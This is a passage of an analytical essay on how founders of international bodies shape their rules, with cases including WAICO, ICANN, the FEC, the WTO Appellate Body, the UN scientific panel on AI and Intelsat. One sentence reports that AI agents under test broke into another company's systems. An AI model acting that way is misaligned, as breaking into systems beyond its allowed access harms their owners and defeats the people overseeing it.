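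The rush to join also caused problems afterwards. Several countries had also joined the subcommittee responsible for document formats, and many of them did not vote on its other business. Some routine ballots failed because at least half of the participating members had to vote for a ballot to be valid. Founders who keep membership open therefore risk failed ballots as well as the loss of their majority, because newcomers who care about one decision can make it harder for the other members to reach any others. A waiting period between joining and voting would have reduced that risk without excluding anyone.

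### WAICO's early members

WAICO also presents itself as open, but its Council must approve each application, so existing members control who joins later, at least formally. The text of the agreement was not yet public when Hárs (2026) wrote *WAICO emerges* two days after the signing, but Magliveras has since examined the text.

The original signatories have not made it hard for other states to become founding members. Twenty-nine states signed on 16 July 2026, Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Another state brought the total to 38 by mid-August. China counts all 38 as founding members, so the title gives the original signatories no advantage over states that signed weeks later. The total had not changed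 about three months later, in November, so recruitment had apparently stalled.

Under the voting rule Magliveras describes, no single member has a veto once the Council has failed to reach consensus. If all 38 members voted, 26 could pass a decision and 13 could block one.

SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the Council may set up working groups and grant observer status to non-member states and other intergovernmental organisations. A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. SESEC's account does not cover the rules on amendment, finance or withdrawal, and they can't be inferred from the rules it does describe. They could matter a great deal, because a state that pays most of a body's budget can have more influence than its vote alone gives it, and leaving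 is a weaker option for members if it takes years.

China's clearest advantage is its influence over the first agenda and staff. It proposed the organisation, and the headquarters is in Shanghai. Yicai reported that in November China's foreign ministry said it would push to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. SESEC lists capacity building first among the organisation's priorities, so China and the organisation have started with much the same programme. But many other members probably want that programme too, so the overlap isn't evidence that China controls the organisation.

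The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China's legislature was the first to ratify it, on 6 November. Treaties normally bind only the states that have ratified them, so the first Council could have as few as three members unless the agreement lets other signatories take part. Two of those three could then adopt the rules of procedure, probably including the chair's powers. Other signatories could prevent this by ratifying quickly.

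An early lead could last longest in technical standards, which WAICO is meant to align. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and says it is unclear whether they will influence the standards or adopt Chinese ones. If ministries in 20 countries buy systems built to a Chinese standard, switching will be difficult no matter how the Council votes, which would be the kind of lock-in Arthur and David described.

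### Seats for companies and civil society

The founders of a multi-stakeholder body also have to decide which interests count as separate groups. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998. In 1999 it divided the people concerned with domain names into seven constituencies, including registries (which run endings such as .com), registrars (which sell names), trademark owners, internet providers and non-commercial organisations. Individuals who owned domain names asked for their own constituency but didn't get one.

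The divisions have changed since then, but they still give some interests far more weight than others. The council that makes policy on generic endings such as .com has two houses. Registries and registrars have six of the seven votes in one house, while business and non-commercial groups share twelve of the thirteen in the other. A policy that binds registries and registrars needs two thirds of each house, or three quarters of one and a majority of the other. Registries and registrars can therefore block such a policy by voting together, even if everyone in the other house supports it.

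New groups can join ICANN without changing the balance of votes between the existing groups. In 2011, its board recognised a new constituency for non-profit organisations concerned with running their own domain names, but the constituency joined the existing non-commercial group and shared its six votes on the council.

Ordinary internet users have fared worse. ICANN's founders planned to let them choose nine of the board's 19 directors. Users elected five directors in an online vote in 2000, including two outspoken critics of ICANN. The board abolished the elections in 2002. Since 2010, groups representing users have chosen one of the 16 voting directors. Governments have only an advisory committee and a non-voting seat on the board. A seat promised by the founders is therefore worth little if the other members can take it away and its holders can't stop them.

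The advisory forum under the EU's AI Act has permanent seats for five organisations. They are the EU agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The European Commission appoints the other members from industry, small firms, civil society and academia for two-year terms, with limited extensions possible.

No consumer group, trade union, organisation of people affected by AI, or AI company has a permanent seat. The Commission can appoint any of them to the forum, but adding a permanent seat would require changing the Act. The forum only advises, so a permanent seat gives its holder information and a hearing but no veto. Still, the Act requires the Commission to consult the forum when it drafts common specifications to use in place of harmonised standards, which guarantees CEN and CENELEC a hearing on any such alternative to their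 standards.

In the text Government.nl published, the Paris Declaration promises a common framework in the name of "policy makers, researchers and developers", but its 18 signatories include no university, research institute, trade union or civil society group. The companies that signed do not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The declaration has some protections for outsiders, including independent evaluation and confidential channels for whistleblowers, but nobody who would use them is a signatory.

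The declaration has no procedure for admitting later signatories but does not forbid them, so the existing 18 could presumably admit others by agreement. The signatories have yet to build the framework or explore whether they need a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents, so those who join later might find the important choices already made. Half of the signatories are companies, and most of these build models that the framework could cover. The companies have no formal veto, and the declaration leaves oversight to national authorities, but a government that wants Anthropic or OpenAI to apply the framework has a reason to accept terms those companies like.

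### When outsiders build their own body

The usual objection to worrying about founders' advantage is that the states they shut out can set up a rival body. Hárs describes Chinese policy in roughly these terms. China has worked inside the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization, where it could gain influence, and has founded parallel development banks because Western governments would not give up their lead in the old ones. Founders who know that outsiders can do this have a reason to offer them better terms. Lipscy's study of outside options gives this argument some support.

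WAICO is an imperfect example because no global body regulated AI when China proposed it. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system, although its agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter. Its nearest Western counterpart is the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France first proposed and the OECD hosts.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper written shortly before the signing, predicted that few states would belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership, mostly because states would choose one camp rather than because they were excluded from the other. It also predicted that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries. Both predictions have held up so far. Of the 37 members that SESEC lists, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are full members of the Global Partnership, and Malaysia is an invited member.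 Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that the original signatories included no major Western democracy.

Founders can also respond to a rival by trying to stop states from joining it. The United States leads Pax Silica, a technology grouping that began with seven countries in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026. The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI, according to TNW's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. In the draft, the department warned them against "duplicative initiatives" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not mention China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it when TNW reported on it.

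A small state can get the most from two rival bodies if it can join both or credibly threaten to switch. If each body demands exclusive membership, the state has to choose once and then loses much of its bargaining power. Rivalry would then weaken the founders' position globally but strengthen it inside each body.

Divided oversight can also miss dangers that a single body would notice. Suppose investigators take a new kind of AI failure seriously only after three similar incidents. Four developers have one incident each, but two report to one body and two to another, and the bodies don't share information. A single body would have seen all four incidents and investigated, but each of these bodies sees only two and does nothing. The leading developers are American and Chinese, so a split along national lines could easily have this effect.

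The split may do less damage at first because the existing groups are doing different work. WAICO is starting with capacity building, while the Paris signatories are mostly concerned with the risks of the most advanced models. But this also means WAICO may do little about some of those risks. Asia Society reports that Chinese regulators concentrate on information security and content, and are unlikely to give much support to proposals about AI escaping human control. It sees better prospects for cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. An agreement to exchange reports on such misuse would restore some of the cooperation lost in the split, without requiring either side to join the other's organisation.

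António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that launched WAICO that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But a seat on an AI body may be worth less than one on the Security Council. The Council's permanent members are hard to bypass because no rival body could issue orders that bind all 193 UN members. An AI testing body has no comparable authority, and it needs access to models. The companies that build the models, and the governments that host those companies, can refuse access whether or not they helped found the body.

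## Were the outcomes unintended?

A government that can refuse an AI oversight body access to models may also have helped write that body's rules, and it may have wanted the body to be weak. If so, a later deadlock that looks like an accident is what the government negotiated for. A rule meant to prevent action and a rule that fails by mistake can have the same result, so evidence of intent has to come from the founding record.

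### Opponents as designers

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe gave the best-known reason to doubt that such outcomes are unintended. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," he wrote. A group that wants a new regulator in the United States rarely has enough votes to ignore its opponents, so it has to make concessions. Opponents who can't stop the regulator ask for features that will make it slow or easy to challenge, such as extra hearings or duties split between several offices.

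One of Moe's examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Trade unions wanted the Labor Department to write workplace safety rules, inspect workplaces and punish violations. Business groups and their allies in Congress wanted to divide these jobs among separate bodies. The final law let the department write rules and inspect workplaces, but allowed employers to appeal against penalties to an independent commission.

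Moe argues that a regulator's supporters weaken it too. They know that opponents may control it one day, so they load it with detailed requirements that a hostile successor couldn't easily ignore. These requirements also hinder a competent, friendly successor.

Pierson, whose work on increasing returns supports the hardening view, doubts that designers control the effects of their rules so well. In *The Limits of Design* (2000), he points out that when politicians focus on the short term, a rule's long-term effects are by-products, even if somebody could have predicted them.

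Designers may also have several aims, or care about only one of a rule's effects. In 1957 France insisted that the treaty founding the European Economic Community require equal pay for men and women, largely because French employers already faced such a requirement and feared cheaper foreign competition. In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled that workers could enforce the equal pay rule in national courts, and the rule became a basis for much wider law against sex discrimination.

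Changed circumstances can lead to outcomes that even careful designers didn't intend. Canada's founders, who had just watched the United States fight a civil war, wanted a strong central government and gave it the power to cancel any provincial law. It last used that power in 1943, and Canada is now one of the world's more decentralised federations.

If Moe is right about a particular rule, the founding record should show that the body's opponents asked for it, and perhaps that its supporters warned against it. The record should instead show that the founders expected something else, or hardly discussed the rule, if Pierson is right. A lack of discussion is the weaker evidence of the two, because people who want to sabotage a body seldom say so.

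### The Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission enforces the law on campaign money. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three of them, and most major decisions need four votes. If commissioners vote with their parties, they tie 3–3 and the commission does nothing. Anyone could have predicted such ties in 1974, when Congress created the commission, or in 1976, when Congress rewrote its rules after a Supreme Court ruling.

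Congress probably foresaw that the Federal Election Commission could deadlock. Its members were designing a body that would investigate their own campaigns, and Wayne Hays, who chaired the House committee responsible for the bill, had opposed an independent commission. Others had a better reason for caution, because Watergate had recently shown how a president could turn officials against his enemies. Senator Alan Cranston warned in 1976 that a future president must not be able to use the commission for harassment. Requiring votes from both parties suited both groups. A federal appeals court said in 2016 that the commission would "regularly deadlock as part of its modus operandi".

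The founders may not have expected so many deadlocks. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who wanted stricter enforcement, reported in 2017 that commissioners had deadlocked on 2.9% of substantive enforcement votes in 2006 and on more than 30% in 2016. The rule was the same in both years, so the increase most likely came from growing disagreement between the parties.

Still, the deadlock was foreseeable, so the fact that it became more common doesn't make it an unintended equilibrium. Attempts to reform the arrangement have also failed. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2019 and 2021 to cut the commission to five seats, which would have prevented ties when every seat was filled. In June 2021 a Senate version got 50 of the 60 votes needed to begin debate.

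### The filibuster

The Senate needed those 60 votes because of the filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to let debate end. The political scientist Sarah Binder argued to a Senate committee in 2010 that senators made the filibuster possible by mistake in 1806, when they deleted their motion for closing debate. They were following the advice of Aaron Burr, who as outgoing vice president in 1805 had told them to tidy their rulebook and named the motion as one they hardly used. Binder found no sign that they were trying to protect minorities or free debate.

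Later events support her account. The House of Representatives kept a very similar motion, which it had adopted in 1789, and from 1811 used it to end debates by majority vote. Binder dates the first real Senate filibuster to 1837, about thirty years after the Senate deleted its motion. If senators had dropped the motion to obstruct business, they would presumably have started sooner. By 1841, when Henry Clay tried to introduce a way to close debate, the minority could threaten to filibuster the proposal itself.

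The evidence that the deletion caused the filibuster is weaker. Another political scientist, Joseph Cooper, argued in 1962 that the early Senate had used the motion to put off awkward questions, not to close debate. On his account, the motion wasn't yet limiting debate when senators gave it up in 1806, though they might later have learned to use it that way, as the House did.

It is also doubtful that most senators have wanted to abolish the filibuster for most of its history, since each of them can use it. It may have originated by accident, but later senators made deliberate choices about it, such as lowering the usual threshold for ending debate from two thirds to three fifths in 1975.

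### The World Trade Organization's appeals body

The governments that set up the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 wanted to end the losing country's veto over rulings in trade disputes. Under the previous system, adopting a ruling required consensus, so the loser could block it. Under the new agreement, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Since losers could no longer block bad rulings, governments added an Appellate Body of seven judges to correct them. They expected few appeals. Peter Van den Bossche, a legal scholar who later became one of the judges, described the body as an afterthought in the negotiations.

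The founders left the appointment of judges to consensus, the normal practice. The United States came to believe that the judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. Each appeal requires three judges, and from 11 December 2019 only one was left. A country that loses a dispute can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, which leaves the ruling without legal effect. The appointment rule has therefore restored much of the veto that the founders took away from losing countries.

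The Appellate Body still had no judges in 2026. About 130 of the WTO's 166 members have backed a proposal to start filling the seats, but the United States has repeatedly refused. Several dozen members, including the European Union, China and Britain, have agreed to use a substitute procedure for appeals among themselves.

This is a much better example of an unintended equilibrium than the election commission. The outcome has lasted for years despite repeated attempts to change it, and most members have formally asked for something else. The founders probably would not have worked so hard to remove the veto over rulings if they had expected the appointment rule to restore it. American critics of the WTO wanted protection from its judges in 1994, but they did not look for it in the appointment rule. Senator Bob Dole won President Clinton's support for a commission of American judges to review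 rulings against the United States, with a possible vote in Congress on leaving the WTO after three bad rulings. The plan never became law, and its sponsors would have had less need for it if they had noticed that the United States could block the appointment of WTO judges.

The Appellate Body would probably still be hearing cases if a majority vote had been enough to appoint its members, though the United States might not have obeyed its rulings.

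### Why the UN left its AI panel without working rules

Unlike the WTO negotiators, who kept a familiar appointment rule, the governments that created the UN's scientific panel on AI wrote no rule for how it would reach decisions. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members with three-year terms and allows no more than two from the same country or employer. The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, and developed and developing countries must each supply one of the co-chairs. The resolution has no voting rule or procedure for approving reports, and it doesn't say who should write them.

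Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explained the omission in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. His bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to work out the rules as well as administer them.

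The omission was deliberate, since other designs were available. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. The omission may also have favored the richer countries, because if governments write no rules, the experts write them, which is close to what those countries wanted. Oweke's side lost that argument, so he may be more inclined than his opponents to describe the result as a gap. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Britain urged them to "agree between themselves" how to write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures, according to the UN record of the meeting. Britain seems to have been content to leave the rules to the experts.

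There is less reason to suspect sabotage of the kind Moe describes. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, and Oweke's account doesn't attribute the vague wording to American pressure. Six months later, the United States objected to the panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate and forced a vote on the appointments, which it lost 117 to 2, with two abstentions.

### How the climate panel differs

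Governments kept much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They are its members, and their plenary adopts its rules on conflicts of interest and on how it makes decisions and prepares reports. Scientists write the reports, but governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line.

| | Climate panel | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
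| Who sets the working rules | Governments | The experts |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The experts |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year |
| Conflicts of interest | Confidential disclosure, which a standing committee reviews | Disclosure required, with no known review committee |

Robert Stavins, an economist who helped write the 2014 report, complained that governments had deleted almost three quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation during line-by-line approval, because any text that made one government uncomfortable had to be removed. The scientists' full chapter kept its findings, but far fewer people read it than the summary. The consensus rule also holds up procedural decisions. At successive meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments failed to agree on when the next set of reports would be due.

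This control was deliberate. According to Shardul Agrawala's 1998 history of the climate panel's origins, the US government pushed for a body of governments partly because some officials did not want to leave the subject to independent scientists. That fits Moe's argument quite well. But the arrangement also gives the climate panel's findings an advantage that the AI panel's reports lack. They are harder to dismiss, because a government that has approved a summary can't easily reject it later.

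### The rules in use

The AI panel first met in March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July. Neither the report nor the panel's FAQ contains a decision rule, so observers have to infer the panel's working rules from what it has done.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, a co-chair, described a stricter standard for agreement at the UN launch. She said that making 40 scientists agree pushes a text toward the centre, and called the report "the minimum we all agree on". If some members reject some of the points, the report isn't the minimum they all agree on, so the two descriptions can't both be exactly right.

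The difference could greatly change what governments read. Suppose the 40 members' estimates of the chance of some harm run from 1% to 40%, with one member at each percentage point. All of them can agree that the chance is at least 1%. If four may dissent, the panel can report at least 5%, and if a bare majority is enough, at least 20%. Reporting only the figure everyone accepts also hides how divided the panel is, because the sentence would be the same if all 40 had said 1%.

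Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, make a similar complaint. They point out that the panel is supposed to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and they want it to publish its threshold for consensus and the views of minorities. They also object that the report doesn't explain how the panel ranked its topics, although its emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

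Rules on conflicts of interest are clearer, because the founding resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and throughout their terms. Members also promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. But the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, and Tucker and colleagues found none in the July report. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

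The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has full discretion over the content of its reports. According to its *FAQ*, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Members prepared the first report through one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and Ressa said they wrote it in about a month and a half. The panel also issues shorter thematic briefs, which Oweke says receive less scientific scrutiny. According to the panel's announcement, it published the first brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York.

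Written rules needn't take long to draft. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, also chairs the separate International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice includes principles and procedures for the report's advisers. The EU has its own scientific panel to help enforce the AI Act. The European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the panel to adopt its rules by simple majority, with its secretariat's agreement, and to include rules on voting.

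### Which habits could harden

Reporting only what nearly everyone accepts is the habit most likely to last. Members have learned to write this way and have little time to learn another. The next annual report is due for the second session of the Global Dialogue, the UN's forum on AI governance, in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Governments that get used to a single agreed text may also dislike one with dissenting views, which would give each of them something to quote in support of its own policy.

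The practice of choosing topics without a stated method could also become entrenched. The July report listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments among possible subjects for briefs. The first brief was instead about losing control of AI agents, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An incident that serious is a good reason to change plans. But if later briefs also favour the interests of the most prominent members, the lack of a method will look more like something that gives those members power over the agenda.

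Private disclosure might also be hard to reverse, because members who joined without expecting to publish their financial interests could reasonably object to being required to do so, and some might resign.

The secretariat may already be a result that the founders didn't want. Oweke reports that governments were unwilling to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on the many UN agencies that work on AI. The resolution asks for support from across the UN system but doesn't exclude the office, and the head of that office now coordinates the secretariat. Governments did get part of what they wanted, because other agencies contribute staff, and the people who help edit and draft the reports answer to the panel on substance. But the office handles fundraising and logistics, and according to the July report, the panel could not have done its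 work without its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund). After a few years in this role, the office could be hard to replace.

There is very little evidence so far that any of these habits has become fixed. The announcement of the September brief, like the July report, presents the findings as those of the whole panel and mentions no disagreement among members. Two examples within three months are weak evidence that the habit is stable. Britain's request for published procedures was still unmet when the first report came out, but the panel was in a hurry. Stronger evidence would be a proposal, such as one to record dissent, that most members supported but could not get adopted.

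The panel could provide evidence against hardening by publishing a decision rule, including minority views in its 2027 report or releasing its members' declarations of interests. The founding resolution would not stop a majority of its 40 members from doing any of these. The General Assembly could also intervene at its review of the UN's wider digital agreement, which is expected in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

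All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029. Habits that depend on the current members could disappear then, especially if few are reappointed. But if the panel still has no written rules, new members may have to ask the secretariat how their predecessors worked. The secretariat, which governments had not wanted in charge, would then be passing on the panel's unwritten rules.

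## Can founders keep the first rules open to change?

The working habits of the UN's AI panel have no end date, although all 40 members' terms end on the same day in 2029. Founders who want later members to reconsider a body's rules have to create an occasion for doing so. They can make the rules expire, start with provisional terms and promise to renegotiate them, or make technical details easier to amend than the rest. They can also divide the work among several bodies, so that a bad rule in one does less damage.

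### Rules that expire

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years, when he calculated that most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead. He thought the power to repeal was a poor substitute, because opponents of an old law would have to organise and win a majority against whoever benefited from it. With an expiry date, the law's supporters have to organise and win a majority to keep it. Madison replied that property rights would become uncertain as each deadline approached, and that people might fight over what should replace the old laws.

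Expiry dates are common in international agreements. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who helped develop the theory of rational design, drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of her 2016 book, more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had a fixed term.

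In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) argues that a fixed term can make cooperation more reliable. States that can't tell who will gain from a deal are reluctant to commit to it permanently, but they may accept and obey terms that they can renegotiate in a few years. In 1962, coffee-exporting countries were arguing over export quotas, which also determined their votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. A fixed term let both sides sign. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that period Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

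The coffee agreements are good evidence that a dominant member can lose some of its advantage through renewals while the arrangement survives. The wider sample is weaker evidence for founders, because it shows that states tend to choose fixed terms when the future is uncertain, but not that their cooperation lasts longer as a result.

Who benefits from an expiry date depends on what happens if members fail to renew the agreement. In the example of five governments that want testing levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, unanimity keeps the level at 20 because the member at 10 refuses any rise. If the agreement lapses unless all five renew it, that member can no longer keep the level at 20 by refusing to agree, but any of the five can now end the agreement.

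Suppose again that each member loses one unit for every point between the actual level and the level it wants. The levels all five would accept then depend on the default.

| If the members don't agree | Levels that all five would accept |
|---|---|
| The level stays at 20 | 20 only |
| All testing stops, which is like a level of 0 | 0 to 20 |
| They test separately, and each loses 30 units | None |
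| They test separately, and each loses 50 units | 40 to 60 |

If a lapse would end all testing, the expiry date strengthens the member at 10. That member is no worse off with no testing, a level of 0, than at 20, so it can demand a cut to 10, and the others will accept because they would lose more from having no tests. If a lapse would leave every member 50 units worse off, the expiry date lets the other four get a level of at least 40, which they could not get before. If a lapse would leave each member only 30 units worse off, the member at 10 will accept nothing above 40 and the member at 90 nothing below 60, so the body ends.

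Founders could let a majority renew the agreement, so that no single member could end it. But the member at 10 would then have to accept whatever the others chose, and might never have joined on those terms. A member that gains from a body's first rules usually has a say in renewing them, because it would not have signed otherwise.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars all its members except five from having nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to have no end date. Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation* that several of America's European allies objected. West Germany feared that the treaty would keep its industry from modern technology. Switzerland doubted that anyone could make a permanent commitment in a field that was changing so fast.

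Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for states that gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The parties could not choose to end the treaty, so this expiry clause was weaker than the one in the five-member example.

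It still gave the states without nuclear weapons an unusual opportunity, because the five nuclear powers, each of which can veto amendments to the treaty, had no veto over the decision on extension.

By 1995 the European allies no longer worried about the treaty's length. Opposition now came from developing countries, which feared that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons without being held accountable, according to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020). Some critics wanted a series of fixed terms to keep up the pressure for disarmament. But by the conference's third week, Canada had collected signatures for indefinite extension from at least 90 states, more than half of the parties, according to the Acronym Institute.

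The parties couldn't agree on how to hold a vote, so the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, asked them to accept without a vote that a majority existed for making the treaty permanent (United Nations, 1995). In return for permanence, Indonesia, South Africa and others obtained stronger review conferences every five years and a list of disarmament goals. Arab states obtained a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Tanzania accepted reluctantly, and its delegate objected that keeping the treaty in its existing form would "perpetuate the inequalities inherent in the Treaty", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *1995 Review and Extension Conference*.

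The nuclear powers have kept few of the promises. Negotiators finished a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and talks on banning the production of material for bombs have made almost no progress. The review conferences work by consensus, and those of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each ended in deadlock over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Many states have argued that the extension was conditional on the other promises, but they have no second extension vote in which to enforce that view.

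Most members probably preferred a permanent treaty to the risk of losing it, so this isn't a clear case of lock-in against a majority's wishes. The end date also gave the European allies what they wanted, which was to sign in the 1960s and wait to see whether their fears came true. But the end date failed as a lasting source of pressure on the nuclear powers, because the clause let members give up all later renewals at the first one. Founders who want repeated renewals have to rule out an indefinite extension from the start.

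### Intelsat's provisional terms

Intelsat, which built and ran the first global system of communications satellites, began under an agreement that its founders called interim. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States reached the agreement with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries in 1964. The Americans wanted a quick success in the space race and were well ahead in the technology. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they couldn't. They accepted American control in exchange for a promise to negotiate definitive terms later.

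| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | No more than 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

Even the interim terms gave America's partners some power. On 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed 12.5% of the votes beyond its own, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

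The default favoured the United States, because the interim terms stayed in force until the definitive ones replaced them. The founders had aimed to finish by the start of 1970, but the new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, after two thirds of the interim members had joined it, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971). Those members also had to hold two thirds of the investment shares. The United States held more than half, so it could have kept the interim terms in force by refusing to join.

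It joined anyway, although Forethought finds that it had tried to make the interim phase last as long as possible. The Americans had already got the kind of satellite they wanted, which was the most important early decision, and they needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. The case shows that a dominant founder will sometimes give up a majority of the votes peacefully. It gives less reason to expect this of founders who care as much about later decisions as about early ones.

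Whether founders want to put off decisions also depends on how they expect power to change. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans had good reason to postpone the hard bargaining. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues more generally that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that are hard to leave. A promise to renegotiate therefore helps whoever gains strength in the meantime, which could be the member that was already dominant.

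Forethought, a research organisation, proposes Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead in AI is growing.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a follow-up its writer calls a work in progress, contains a draft treaty. Nine countries would found the project, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The treaty's terms would be interim, and members would have to agree on definitive ones within five years after AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no provision for what happens if they miss that deadline, and five years after AGI the strongest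 member might have little need of the others.

Votes would follow ownership, with 52% for the United States and 15% for the other eight founders together. Amending the treaty would take two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any amendment. It might also be able to pass one alone. Other investors, including companies, could buy up to 23% of the shares, but companies would have no votes. If companies bought all of that 23%, and only voting shares counted toward the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. In the summary of the proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which would guard against this, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

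### Easier changes to technical details

Members usually need to update a body's numbers and lists far more often than its principles. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a separate procedure for such updates. The parties can adjust the timetable for any chemical the treaty already covers. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party without ratification about six months after official notice, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

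The parties made adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, always by consensus. The original treaty required them only to halve their use of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons, by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the richer countries' deadline up to 1996. Amendments have been much slower. In 2009 a few governments proposed adding hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate and had replaced some of the older chemicals. The parties agreed in 2016, and the United States ratified that amendment in 2022.

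The procedure doesn't fully explain the faster changes. Companies were developing substitutes, the evidence of damage was getting stronger, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the transition. Action on hydrofluorocarbons was delayed partly because they don't harm the ozone layer and some governments thought another treaty should deal with them. The option of a vote may still have mattered even though nobody used it, as it did when Ireland gave way over European fish tariffs.

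An AI body could use such a procedure for its list of dangerous capabilities or for the amount of computing power above which a model needs testing. The main difficulty is that these details also determine which companies must submit their models. If raising a threshold would exempt a large developer, that developer's government will fight over the adjustment as hard as it would over an amendment.

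The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar shortcut. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change that number unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to do this lasts for five years, then renews automatically for five more unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

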